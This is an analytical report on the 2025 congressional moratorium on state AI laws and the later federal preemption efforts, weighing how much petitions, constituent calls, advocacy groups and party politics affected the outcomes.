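Supporters of the moratorium were responding to a real problem, the difficulty of complying with many different state AI laws. The Markup cites Stanford researchers who counted 131 AI laws enacted by 43 states since 2016. California alone had 20, and its legislature was considering 30 more. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told Cruz that it was very hard to imagine complying with 50 different sets of rules.

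The American Innovators Network, which speaks for startups, argued that the burden would fall hardest on small companies. A startup with five employees that sells software for screening job applicants in a dozen states may have to follow a dozen definitions of a high-risk system and produce a dozen kinds of report. A company like Google can hire lawyers to do this. The group's argument appears in *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*, a collection of endorsements that Cruz's staff published for the Senate Commerce Committee. The US Chamber of Commerce, the National Association of Manufacturers and the National Retail Federation also supported a pause.

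Supporters also argued that AI products cross state lines, so a strict law in one large state can set the rules for people who never elected its legislature. Mike Flood, a Republican congressman from Nebraska, compared AI with privacy, where even state-regulated insurers ask for a federal standard. Cruz pointed to the 1990s, when the Clinton administration regulated the internet lightly and American companies overtook their European rivals. He told the Daily Caller News Foundation that heavy state regulation could cause the United States to lose its lead over China in the same way.

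These are mostly arguments for a federal standard, but the moratorium didn't contain one. It would have suspended existing state laws at once and left Congress free to do nothing for a decade. *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB*, a commentary published just after the vote, points out that Congress could have waited to see which state laws caused trouble and then overridden those. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute defended the pause as a way to put getting regulation right ahead of getting it fast. His argument would have been more persuasive if Congress had been close to agreeing on a bill.

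Several leading opponents also wanted a federal standard but thought it should come before any moratorium. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, said on May 22 that Congress could not call for a moratorium until it had passed a law of its own.

### What the campaigns counted

The first published totals came from petitions. By June 4, people had signed more than 25,000 petitions organised by Americans for Responsible Innovation, Accountable Tech and Public Citizen, according to Axios' *Nonprofits launch petition against AI moratorium* (2025). On June 17, Common Sense Media's *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate* (2025) announced the result of a joint petition organised by Common Sense Media, Consumer Reports, those three groups and some other nonprofits.

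On the day of the vote, Demand Progress (2025), a progressive advocacy group, reported the largest figure, saying its campaigns had driven more than 100,000 people "to warn Congress about reckless AI policies". That wording isn't limited to the moratorium, and the group didn't say when it started counting or whether these people had called, written or signed a petition.

On June 30, Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, and Mike Davis, who runs a conservative legal group called the Article III Project, spent hours on Bannon's daily show, *War Room*, urging viewers to call their senators and reject "AI amnesty" for large technology companies. In *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*, a July 2025 article for The Verge, Nguyen quotes Davis as saying that "3,000 people made 9,000 contacts with their home state senators." Davis also said the calls had kept the Senate switchboards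 busy "all day and all night".

Other groups asked for calls but published no totals. Fight for the Future's *Don't let Congress block AI regulations for 10 years!* offered visitors to its website patch-through calls with a suggested script. The Writers Guild of America East gave out the Capitol switchboard number. Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Statement on Resounding Rebuke of AI Regulation Moratorium in the Senate* (2025) says the group's members and many others called their senators. On the other side, the American Innovators Network told The Texas Tribune it was using targeted emails, calls and texts to support the moratorium.

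| Campaign | Date of total | Unit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans for Responsible Innovation and two partners, reported by Axios | June 4 | Signed petitions | Over 25,000 |
| Joint petition, announced by Common Sense Media | June 17 | Signers | Over 60,000 |
| Demand Progress | July 1 | People, on AI policy generally | Over 100,000 |
| *War Room* viewers, according to Davis | After the vote | People and contacts | 3,000 people, 9,000 contacts |
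| Fight for the Future | None | Calls | Not published |
| Writers Guild of America East | None | Calls | Not published |
| Consumer Federation of America | None | Calls | Not published |
| American Innovators Network (in favour) | None | Emails, calls and texts | Not published |

The four published figures for people and signatures add up to about 188,000, but the number of different people who signed or wrote about the moratorium could be as low as 60,000. The June 17 total probably includes most or all of the 25,000 signatures from June 4, because the same groups organised both. Many of Demand Progress's supporters may also have signed the joint petition, and others may have written about a different AI issue.

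*War Room*'s audience probably overlapped little with the others. Davis's total is the only one that distinguishes people from contacts, but he didn't explain how he got it. If each of the 3,000 people contacted both of their senators, the average office heard from 60 people. Tennessee has about 2 percent of the country's population, so Blackburn would have heard from about 60 too, although a conservative show probably has more viewers there than population alone would suggest. By the same calculation, about 1,200 of her constituents would have signed the joint petition.

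On an ordinary bill, an office would notice sixty callers in a day. In the Michigan experiment on anti-bullying policy, targets of 22 calls seemed to sway state legislators. But this was the Senate's busiest week of the year, and people were calling about the budget bill for many other reasons. In the last week of May, users of 5 Calls, an app that provides scripts for calling Congress, made 17,600 calls about a provision limiting judges' power to enforce contempt rulings and 13,658 about cuts to Medicare and Medicaid, according to All Rise News. AI was not among the app's top five topics, the fifth of which had 7,142 calls. These figures predate most of the campaign against the moratorium, so they are weak evidence about late June, but they are among the few outside indications of what people were calling senators about.

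Callers also gave different reasons for the same request. Fight for the Future's script was about algorithms that discriminate in housing, jobs and health care. One appeal that circulated among people worried about catastrophic risks included a warning to senators that AI could cause mass harm within a few years. It also suggested contacting Budget Committee members from states other than the caller's, whose offices would have had little reason to log the calls. *War Room* guests talked about Big Tech, copyright and the censorship of conservatives. An office that recorded only positions would have counted all these callers on the same side, while a weekly report on their reasons might have shown several unrelated complaints.

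The best evidence of wider opinion was a poll by Common Sense Media and Echelon Insights, which included people who would never phone a senator. More than four in five voters, including over three-quarters of Republicans, agreed that America "shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade". The wording favoured the poll sponsor's side, so the true level of opposition to the moratorium was probably lower.

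### From the compromise to the vote

Blackburn had opposed the moratorium for more than five weeks when she and Cruz announced a compromise on Sunday, June 29. It shortened the ban to five years and exempted state laws on children's online safety and on the use of a person's name, image or likeness. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, welcomed the compromise, as did the R Street Institute in *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*. Cruz later said that Trump had called it "a terrific agreement".

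The exemptions protected a state law only if it didn't place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. A law that forbids companies to copy a singer's voice with AI without the singer's consent burdens AI systems by design, so a technology company could argue in court that the law wasn't exempt. A coalition of more than 130 organisations raised this objection on Monday, and Cantwell's staff published its statement alongside many others in the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*.

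LawAI, a legal research institute, had spotted the problem on Sunday night. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* reports that advocacy groups sent its analysis to Senate leaders on Monday.

Davis phoned Bannon at 8 a.m. on Monday, June 30, and asked to take over the first hour of *War Room*. According to Nguyen, Bannon spoke to Blackburn as soon as Davis went off air and told her his audience would make as many calls as she needed. By 2 p.m. a Republican technology lobbyist had heard that Blackburn would offer an amendment to strip the provision. At about 6 p.m. Bannon announced on his show that she would vote against the moratorium, while a Republican aide was telling reporters that the deal was still in place.

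Blackburn confirmed her withdrawal at about 8 p.m. and filed her amendment an hour later, with Cantwell as a cosponsor. Susan Collins, a moderate Republican from Maine, then signed on. Cruz still thought he could win, and told a reporter that "the night is young". But Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group that had concerns about the moratorium, later recalled that by about 1 a.m. everyone had realised the moratorium didn't have enough votes. The roll call came shortly after 4 a.m. on July 1, and Cruz voted to remove his own provision.

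### Who opposed the moratorium before the broadcast

Opponents needed 51 votes to pass an amendment, since a tie would have defeated it. Assuming all 47 Democrats voted together, they needed four Republicans. The Texas Tribune named four prominent opponents on June 27, three days before the *War Room* campaign. Gross (2025) named a fifth, Jerry Moran of Kansas, in *Changes made to AI moratorium amid bill's 'vote-a-rama'*. The Congressional Record (2025) lists Lisa Murkowski of Alaska as another cosponsor of Blackburn's amendment, but doesn't give the hour she joined.

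| Republican senator | Position before June 30 | On June 30 and July 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Marsha Blackburn | Opposed from May 22; agreed to the compromise on June 29 | Withdrew and filed the amendment |
| Josh Hawley | Opposed from May 22 | Remained opposed |
| Rand Paul | Said on June 26 that he would support an amendment | Remained opposed |
| Ron Johnson | Prominent opponent by June 27 | Expected to vote against the moratorium |
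| Jerry Moran | Unclear | Expected to vote against the moratorium |
| Susan Collins | Unclear | Cosponsored the amendment |
| Lisa Murkowski | Unclear | Cosponsored the amendment |

On paper, then, opponents already had exactly 51 votes in the week before the broadcast. This helps explain why Cruz negotiated with Blackburn. If she accepted a deal and nobody replaced her, opponents would be one vote short.

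The count on Monday was less clear. Nguyen describes the Senate as deadlocked at 50–50 after Blackburn rejoined Hawley and Paul, a count that leaves out Johnson and Moran. A reporter that evening counted three likely Republican votes against Cruz. Some of the senators in the table may have opposed a ten-year ban but been willing to accept the compromise. If so, Blackburn's withdrawal decided the outcome. If the other six all opposed the compromise too, Cruz would have lost even with her support. Cruz thought the deal would have "passed easily" if she had stayed, though he had an obvious reason to blame one colleague.

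Republican state officials had been objecting for weeks. In May, 40 attorneys general from both parties signed a letter against the moratorium, the Nashville Scene reports. By early June, 260 state legislators from both parties had also written to Congress. On June 27, 17 Republican governors led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, Trump's former press secretary, asked congressional leaders to remove the provision.

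These letters were probably more useful to a wavering Republican than calls from strangers. A senator who defied the White House on AI could point to most of the party's governors, who could not be dismissed as left-wing activists. The officials also knew firsthand the laws they would have to stop enforcing. Texas, Cruz's own state, had just passed a broad AI law, and his proposal would have made it choose between the law and the money. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator there, complained that her legislature would not meet again for almost two years to repair the damage.

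The letters help explain why Cruz had to offer a compromise, but not why it collapsed, because Blackburn accepted it two days after the governors wrote and more than a month after attorneys general first objected.

### Blackburn's reasons for withdrawing

Tennessee's music industry better explains Blackburn's behaviour. In 2024 the state passed the ELVIS Act, which prohibits the use of AI to copy a person's voice or likeness without permission. Blackburn cited it in her first public objection on May 22, according to IAPP's *Congressional pushback on proposed US state-level AI law moratorium increases*. She had also spent years promoting the Kids Online Safety Act, a federal bill that would require platforms to protect children. Transformer cites a Politico report that she accepted the compromise partly because she thought it would make Cruz more likely to advance that bill.

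Her positions followed these two interests. She opposed the moratorium while it threatened the ELVIS Act, accepted a version that seemed to protect both musicians and children, and withdrew her support after critics showed that the protection might not work. Cruz had insisted for days that the ELVIS Act was safe because his text didn't cover laws of general application. Tennessee's attorney general, Jonathan Skrmetti, a Republican ally of Blackburn on this issue, had already disagreed before the compromise.

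Blackburn said in a statement on Monday night that the language was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most", which suggests she had heard from the groups the exemptions were meant to satisfy. Common Sense Media had said that day that the two senators had written the text without its input and that it strongly opposed the result. Americans for Responsible Innovation warned that the ban could still apply to the ELVIS Act. The previous week, Megan Garcia and other bereaved parents had written to senators asking them to remove the provision. Garcia is suing the maker of a chatbot that she says pushed her 14-year-old son to kill himself.

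Blackburn gave similar reasons afterwards. On the Senate floor, she spoke of "problems with the language" (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*). A week later, she cited the ELVIS Act, the dangers to children and the opposition of governors and attorneys general, but didn't mention calls (Blackburn, 2025, *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win for Children*). Politicians rarely say that pressure changed their minds, so this omission isn't strong evidence that calls had no effect. But she had given the same reasons in May, when she had no reversal to explain.

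The argument that the calls changed the outcome rests mainly on timing. Cruz seemed to have the votes on Monday morning, and by Monday night the deal had collapsed. Davis said that Google and Meta had the moratorium "in the bag" at 10 a.m. that day. Nguyen reports that Republican staffers and conservative technology lobbyists, most of whom were not natural allies of Bannon and Davis, were trying to track the votes and attributed the reversal entirely to the two men. Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risks, also said that events had gone basically as the two men described.

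The legal analysis also reached Senate leaders on Monday, the day of the broadcast, so timing alone can't separate the effects of the two. In his own account, Bannon gives more weight to his conversation with Blackburn than to his viewers' calls. They spoke right after Davis's hour on air, when viewers had had little time to phone anyone, and Bannon offered her the viewers' future support. A spokesperson for Blackburn later disputed that Bannon had persuaded her to leave the deal.

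Despite these objections, the calls may have contributed to Blackburn's decision. She was about to break an agreement with a powerful committee chairman and go against the White House on a bill that Trump badly wanted. Even if the defects in the text gave her the reason, a promise of support from one of the most popular shows among Trump's voters may have made it much safer to act the same day. The thousands of contacts made the promise credible. On this reading, the callers were part of the cause, but mostly because Blackburn already agreed with them. Congressional staff have told researchers that constituents' messages matter more when a bill divides a party, and this one clearly did.

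Advocacy groups also deserve some credit. Transformer argues that Blackburn might not have changed her mind without the work of Encode, Americans for Responsible Innovation and LawAI. Their most useful contribution on Monday was probably a specific legal objection addressed to Blackburn, who had already said what she wanted to protect. During the dispute over SB 1047 in California, specific complaints about the text also led to amendments more clearly than mass calls did.

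### Trump's silence and the votes for the whole bill

Associated Press' *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025) reports that, by Davis's account, he also texted Trump and advised him to stay neutral. Lutnick, Cruz and David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, were pressing him to support the moratorium. Its lobbyists expected a public statement from Trump at about 1 a.m., but it never came.

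Trump's endorsement of the compromise could have changed the result. Thom Tillis, a Republican senator from North Carolina, had just announced his retirement after a clash with Trump over the budget bill, and other Republicans had reason to fear a primary challenge. Nguyen describes them waiting through the night for Trump to give them political cover to support it. If Davis's messages kept Trump silent, one well-connected activist may have influenced the vote more than all the callers combined. But only Davis has described those messages in any detail, and Trump had good reason to stay quiet even without advice.

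An all-out effort to save the moratorium could have defeated the budget bill, the administration's main legislation, over one minor provision. Tillis and Paul had said they would vote against the bill, so Republican leaders could lose only one more vote. Johnson and Murkowski were both undecided on the bill and opposed to the moratorium. The Washington Times (2025) reports that Majority Leader John Thune was still negotiating with Murkowski over food assistance after 3:30 a.m. The Senate eventually passed the bill 51–50, with Vice President Vance breaking the tie.

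The moratorium also put the bill at risk in the House. The House had first passed the bill by one vote, and Greene had threatened to vote against it if it came back with the moratorium. On July 3, the House approved the Senate's version by 218–214. Two more Republican defections would have defeated it, because a bill fails in the House on a tied vote.

The slim majority therefore seems the most important condition for the defeat. Cruz could have ignored Blackburn, her state's musicians, the legal analysis and the viewers of *War Room* if there had been 60 Republican senators, but there were only 53, so a handful of unhappy Republicans could block the moratorium. The Markup gives much the same explanation, that a small rebellion was enough because the Democrats were united.

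### How many senators really opposed it

The 99–1 vote greatly overstates the opposition to the moratorium. By the end of the night, seven Republicans were known to oppose it or were expected to. With 47 Democrats, they would have made 54 votes against it. On the lower counts circulating that evening, the real margin might have been 51 to 49.

*AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB* quotes Neil Chilson, an AI policy analyst who supported the moratorium, on why the vote was so lopsided. He said Blackburn's withdrawal threw Republicans into disorder just before the final vote on the whole bill, so their leaders asked everyone to vote for her amendment. According to Chilson, they wanted a 100–0 result to reunite the party and make it clear that the tally wasn't a real count of support. He called the outcome "a really close win for opponents".

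He had an interest in making the defeat look narrow, but other evidence supports him. Cruz negotiated a deal to save the provision, then two days later urged the Senate to remove it and voted to do so. A unanimous vote would also spare Republican senators from choosing publicly between the White House and their governors. Once Cruz had lost, a Republican who voted to keep the moratorium would have angered Bannon's audience and gained nothing.

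Even Tillis's vote, the only one to keep the moratorium, is weak evidence of support for it. He opposed the wider budget bill, was about to retire and had played no real part in the dispute over AI. According to *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB*, he was voting against every amendment on principle.

Some Republicans may have sincerely changed their minds during the night as others came out against the provision. We can't tell from the recorded vote which senators did so and which followed their leaders' instructions. But Blackburn's description of the result as "an overwhelming bipartisan majority" is a poor guide to how the Senate would vote on a similar proposal, especially one that really exempted the laws she cared about. Transformer's editor guessed that a moratorium covering only rules on extreme risks, like those in SB 1047, would have passed.

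Trump signed the budget bill on July 4 without the moratorium. Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House committee that first added the moratorium, was already promising to try again.

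## Later attempts to override state AI laws, from November 2025

In November 2025, less than five months after the Senate removed the moratorium, Republican leaders again sought preemption, the overriding of state laws by a federal one. They tried to add it to the annual defence bill but gave up on December 2. On December 11 Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. In 2026 members of Congress wrote several bills that would override some of those laws, but Congress had passed none of them by early December.

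Both sides kept asking citizens to contact Congress but published far fewer totals than in June 2025. The groups that had fought the moratorium seem to have released no new counts of calls or letters. The only large numbers came from Build American AI, an industry-backed group that wanted a single national rule.

### The defence bill

House Majority Leader Steve Scalise wanted to add preemption of state AI laws to the National Defense Authorization Act, a military policy bill that Congress has passed every year for more than six decades. Quinlan (2025) reported on November 19, in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, that Republicans were circulating the language again. David Sacks led a late White House push for preemption, according to Fisher Phillips' *Congress Again Drops Bid to Block State AI Laws*.

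Adding an override of state AI laws to the must-pass defence bill was attractive because members are reluctant to vote against the whole military budget plan over one provision they dislike. But unlike the budget bill, the defence bill needed 60 votes in the Senate, so Republicans would have needed at least seven Democrats, and every Democrat had voted against the moratorium in July.

The app 5 Calls offered a script against the new attempt, titled *Protect State-Level AI Regulation*. Callers give their name, city and postcode and demand that the member oppose "any legislative provision that blocks state-level regulation of AI". The script asks people who reach voicemail to leave their full street address so that the office counts the call, which is sensible because offices check addresses first. The app also told users that the plan looked unlikely to proceed.

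Action Network's *Stop Congress from deregulating AI*, sponsored by a group in Seattle, asked people to write to both their senators and their representative. It warned of Elon Musk's robotaxis and said that, "depending on the final language", the measure could stop local governments from restricting data centres. The sponsors evidently didn't know how the provision would be worded, so their supporters could tell Congress that they disliked preemption but couldn't point to a defect in the text the way critics of Blackburn's compromise had in June.

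Issue One Action, a political reform group, told supporters by email that the provision would "kill more than 1,000 existing laws" and asked them to write to their senators. Other counts are much lower. The Congressional Progressive Caucus (2025), which also opposed the provision, put the 2025 total at around 100 measures in 38 states, and Stanford researchers had earlier counted 131 AI laws since 2016. Issue One Action's figure may include bills that states had introduced but not passed.

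Organised groups did publish totals for their own letters. In MacKenzie's *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA*, Americans for Responsible Innovation reports that over 290 state lawmakers wrote to Congress, up from 260 during the moratorium fight. Faith leaders, whistleblowers and unions sent separate letters. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, credited a "movement that clapped back".

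Scalise told reporters on December 2 that the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption but that Republicans were looking at others, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). He didn't mention calls or letters. Neenan (2025) reports fierce opposition from Democrats and from several Republican lawmakers and governors. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* blames the supporters' strategy of opening with a ban and no serious federal standard to replace state laws, which united child-safety groups, Steve Bannon's wing of the Republican party, AI safety advocates and the left against them.

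These explanations are compatible, and none requires a large volume of constituent contact. Scalise needed Democratic votes in the Senate and could not count on all Republicans, so dropping the provision was the safest way to pass the defence bill. Calls may have strengthened some members' opposition. The Progressive Caucus's vote to oppose the provision was probably less of a threat, because many progressives vote against the defence bill anyway.

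### The July vote as an argument for calling

Organisers used the 99–1 vote to recruit people for the new campaign. Issue One Action told supporters that "your voice — and others like it — helped put it to a stop". The Action Network letter said that "Americans spoke up" and the Senate then voted. A second letter campaign, Action Network's *Tell Congress to Oppose an AI Regulation Ban*, credited Blackburn, Cantwell and other senators with leading the challenge, which is closer to what happened. It also said that the House's version of the budget bill did not include the ban, although the House had passed the bill with the ban in it in May.

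The vote is weak evidence that constituent contact works, because Blackburn had her own reasons for opposing the moratorium and most Republicans joined her only once it had lost. But the claim that contact worked may still bring in callers. Many people in Neblo's survey thought that members of Congress don't care about their concerns, and a recent victory is an obvious answer to that.

The vote may also have put direct pressure on Congress. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Last Minute AI Law Preemption May Sneak Into the NDAA* quotes the group's executive director, Eric Gastfriend, saying congressional leaders should have learned that a last-minute push was "a total non-starter". The Progressive Caucus also cited the tally. Every Republican senator except Tillis had voted on the record against the moratorium, including those who had privately supported it, and would have had to explain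 switching sides. The July vote overstated opposition to the moratorium, but the pressure it created may have added to the actual opposition by November.

### The industry's campaign for one national rule

Build American AI is the advocacy arm of Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections). Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported the launch of Build American AI in October 2025. Build American AI is a nonprofit and, unlike the super PAC, doesn't have to disclose its donors. Leading the Future's backers include OpenAI's Greg Brockman, Andreessen Horowitz and Ron Conway's firm SV Angel. Conway and Andreessen Horowitz had also fought SB 1047 in California.

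On November 24 the super PAC started a $10 million campaign for a national policy that would override state laws. Newsio's *AI super PAC launches $10 million campaign pushing ‘uniform’ national policy* (2025) describes a memo in which the group promised television, digital and social media advertising, and 10,000 calls to lawmakers' offices that week. It was Thanksgiving week, when most lawmakers are away from Washington, and the group does not seem to have said how many calls it completed.

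If 10,000 calls were spread evenly over the 535 voting members of Congress, each office would receive about 19. That is close to the 22 calls that seemed to sway legislators in the Michigan experiment, but it would add only modestly to a congressional office's phone traffic, and the president and party leaders had already taken sides on the subject. If the same campaign had focused on 20 undecided members, each would have received 500 calls, which any office would notice. The memo's targets for the calls are not public.

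Nathan Leamer, the director of Build American AI, had access that these callers lacked. On November 18 he posted a photograph of himself at the White House and said he was there to discuss a national AI framework. Newsio reports that on the same day Trump called on social media for "one Federal Standard" to replace the 50 states' separate rules. The visit may have influenced the post, but according to Cruz, Trump had already welcomed the Blackburn–Cruz compromise in June, so he probably needed little persuading.

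The group can also affect elections, which may matter more to lawmakers than its calls. Gizmodo's *Marc Andreessen Backed Super PAC Pours Millions Into Fighting State AI Regulations* reports that the super PAC's first target was Alex Bores, a New York assembly member and cosponsor of the RAISE Act who was running for Congress. A lawmaker who gets a call from one of the group's supporters may reasonably wonder whether it will spend against them next. Opposing groups such as 5 Calls and Issue One Action could offer volunteers and voters, but neither was reported to have $100 million for the midterms.

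By February 2026, Build American AI said it had signed up more than 500,000 supporters and wanted a million by Memorial Day in late May. Axios' *AI advocacy group touts 500,000 supporters* (2026) reports that the group built this list through online petitions and digital outreach, and that supporters were calling offices, signing petitions and sending letters. The group gave no figures for any of these actions. If the supporters were spread evenly, each House district would have about 1,150, but someone who signed an online petition may never have contacted their representative.

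Axios compares the list with the cryptocurrency industry's claim to have mobilised 52 million people in 2023, or about one American adult in five. That number is more plausible as a count of cryptocurrency owners than of people who did anything political, and it shows how loosely industry groups can define a supporter. Build American AI's figure is much smaller and could well be a true count of names. A survey of a random sample from the list would help to show how many people remember joining and have contacted Congress.

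Other groups made the same case with less emphasis on callers. Building America's Future, a conservative nonprofit, spent six figures on advertising that urged Congress to pass a single standard, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *Pro-Trump Group Wades Into GOP Battle Over AI Regulation*. In January, Independent Women (2026) posted a letter in which Leamer, Americans for Prosperity, Americans for Tax Reform and others asked Congress for temporary preemption. Neil Chilson, who had described the July vote as a close win for opponents, also signed it.

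| Campaign for a national rule | Disclosed spending or funds | Disclosed contact |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future and Build American AI, November 2025 | $10 million campaign | 10,000 calls planned in one week |
| Build American AI, February 2026 | Not given for contact | Over 500,000 supporters; no message total |
| Building America's Future | Six-figure advertising | None |
| Coalition letter, January 2026 | None | One letter from organisations |

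After these campaigns, Build American AI still had about $50 million in cash by late August, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026), although the group announced that figure with a new campaign about data centres. The cost of a call can't be worked out from either the $10 million or the $50 million, because the same funds also pay for advertising and research.

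### The executive order

Trump signed the order on December 11, 2025. It set up a task force in the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws and directed the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funding from states with laws the administration objected to. Both measures were in the draft that 5 Calls had described to its users in November.

The threat to broadband money had backfired on Cruz in June, when he needed senators' votes, but a president can sign an executive order without them. Congress can cancel an order by passing a law, but Trump could veto it. Overriding the veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone voted, whereas opponents of the moratorium had needed 51 senators in July.

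Members of Congress therefore could not easily do what callers wanted. The introduction to the 5 Calls script urged people to demand that members condemn the administration's threats, but the suggested wording for the call covered only legislation. Issue One Action's email warned that an order was expected the next day, then asked supporters to write to their senators about the defence bill. That was probably the better use of a letter, since senators could still affect the bill.

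The order did not suspend any state law by itself. Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act later that month, and states could defend their laws in court. A constituent who wanted those laws to survive might have had more effect by contacting a governor, a state attorney general or a state legislator worried about losing broadband funds than by contacting Congress. The campaigns against preemption still addressed Congress, where supporters of the order wanted a more durable version of it.

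After Trump signed the order, Demand Progress said in a petition that he needed Congress to make his policy legally binding. It asked House Democrats, particularly the members of their commission on AI, to reject any deal. The target was realistic because the order bound agencies but couldn't override state laws as an act of Congress could, and Democrats could block such an act in the Senate. No signature total for the petition seems to be public.

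### Blackburn's draft and the White House framework

The order's supporters in Congress still had to write a law. In March 2026, the same month the White House published its national framework, Blackburn released a discussion draft called the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. The draft includes the Kids Online Safety Act, protections for creators and a duty of care for developers, and would let both individuals and state attorneys general sue over harms.

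Senator Marsha Blackburn relied on endorsements in her campaign for the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. *Blackburn Announces Growing Momentum for TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2026) names 22 organisations and a former FBI agent as supporters. Ten of the organisations represent creators, publishers or the entertainment industry, which fits her interest in Tennessee's musicians. The list also includes several opponents of the moratorium, such as Encode, Americans for Responsible Innovation and Mike Davis's Article III Project.

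Davis, who had urged *War Room* viewers in June to call against the moratorium, now praised a bill that would end the "50-state patchwork". His two positions are more consistent than they seem, because many people opposed the moratorium for offering no federal protections in return, and Blackburn's draft offered a long list. Support like his also suggests that a citizen who called against the moratorium might favour some versions of preemption. An office that had logged the June calls only as "against overriding state AI laws" would have missed this.

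Blackburn's office does not seem to have published a count of constituents who wrote about the draft, and the draft does not appear to have moved through a committee. That spring, The Daily Signal reported that Build American AI planned meetings with legislators, panel events and regular communication with policymakers about the framework.

### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

On June 4, 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The draft would have required large developers to undergo an independent safety audit twice a year. In exchange, states would have lost, for three years, some of their power to regulate AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

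The main dispute was over how far the bill would override state laws. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes a ban on state rules for developing AI models, which would have overridden a California law requiring companies to summarise their training data. Critics thought the ban would reach further. The Tech Oversight Project's *Obernolte and Trahan's Constituents Oppose Their Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (2026) argued that companies could claim that laws on chatbot safety or discrimination were also laws about model development. Critics had raised much the same worry about the wording of the Blackburn–Cruz compromise.

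The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, released polls from both sponsors' districts on the day the draft came out.

| District and sample | Opposed weakening laws on catastrophic risk | Opposed weakening chatbot laws |
|---|---|---|
| Obernolte's, 866 likely voters, May 14–15 | 56% | 58% |
| Trahan's, 637 likely voters, May 19–20 | 63% | 71% |

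Butler and Nickerson found in New Mexico that district polls can change legislators' votes. But these pollsters surveyed voters two to three weeks before the draft was public, and asked about "weakening" laws, a word that few voters like. The draft combined preemption with new federal audits, and a voter could oppose weakening a state law but accept preemption in exchange for audits. The results are useful evidence that voters in both districts wanted protections, but readers can infer little from them about what voters thought of this draft.

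Companies also met directly with people who would handle AI legislation. In late May, the ITI Institute, a nonprofit linked to a technology trade association, flew a dozen congressional aides to Austin for three days of tours, dinners and briefings with Google, Nvidia, Dell and others. Shaw (2026) reports in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* that the aides included senior lawyers on the House subcommittee that oversees AI and staff for two leaders of the Democrats' AI task force.

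The aides returned four days before Obernolte and Trahan published the draft. The 269-page bill must have been mostly finished by then, so the trip probably explains little of its text. The trip could still have affected how the aides advised their bosses on what came next, a possibility worth taking seriously given the experiment by Grose and colleagues on taking legislators' staff to dinner.

Opposition to the draft came mostly through organisations. The Tech Oversight Project had already led more than 40 groups in urging Trahan to reject a deal that affected state laws. On June 18, the Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Joins Letter Calling on Congress* (2026) announced a letter from over 130 organisations. They asked Congress to "set a strong federal floor, and let the states build on it", and said they did not oppose a national approach. Parts of industry and labour also objected.

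Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. It applies to developers of the most advanced models, and their duties vary with their size. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists independent audits, incident reporting and assessments of catastrophic risk among these duties. The bill still sets uniform national standards in these areas but overrides fewer state laws than the draft.

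This is the clearest change in any of the preemption bills after outside criticism. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of AI companies, said the sponsors had improved the bill "after substantial engagement and feedback" and praised its narrower preemption. Purser had reason to praise sponsors who wanted more audits, but the two texts do differ. The influential feedback seems to have come from policy groups that could suggest other wording. Calls and letters from constituents may have helped those groups get a hearing, but there is no published count of either, and no sponsor appears to have mentioned them.

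LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the bill was referred to two House committees on the day it was introduced, with no later action by September. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported on September 17 that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. One measure in that report sounds like the FRONTIER Act. If it is, LegiScan's record was incomplete. By either account, the full House had not voted on the bill.

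### The Senate talks

In the Senate, Cruz was working on another bill with Majority Leader John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the draft would override state laws, require developers to try to prevent catastrophic risks and let the government stop the release of unsafe models. Reuters based its report on aides and other people close to the talks. Cruz had cancelled a committee session on AI before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety, and in mid-September he said there might be another session.

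Nobody had published the bill's text by then, but opponents of preemption could still ask people to write about the general idea. Another petition from Demand Progress, against what it called a Trump–Cruz measure, asked for "a wave of constituents" to contact their lawmakers. But the three senators writing the bill represent Texas, South Dakota and Minnesota, where about one in nine Americans live, so people in other states would have been contacting senators who weren't writing it.

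### Who could act on a call

The November campaign against preemption achieved its aim, but the campaigns that mentioned the order did not. The main difference was who had to agree. The outcomes are not evidence that people called more often or more persuasively about the defence bill. The side with the only published call target lost the fight over that bill, just as supporters of SB 1047 lost despite having more recorded callers.

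| Attempt | Whose agreement it needed | Last recorded step |
|---|---|---|
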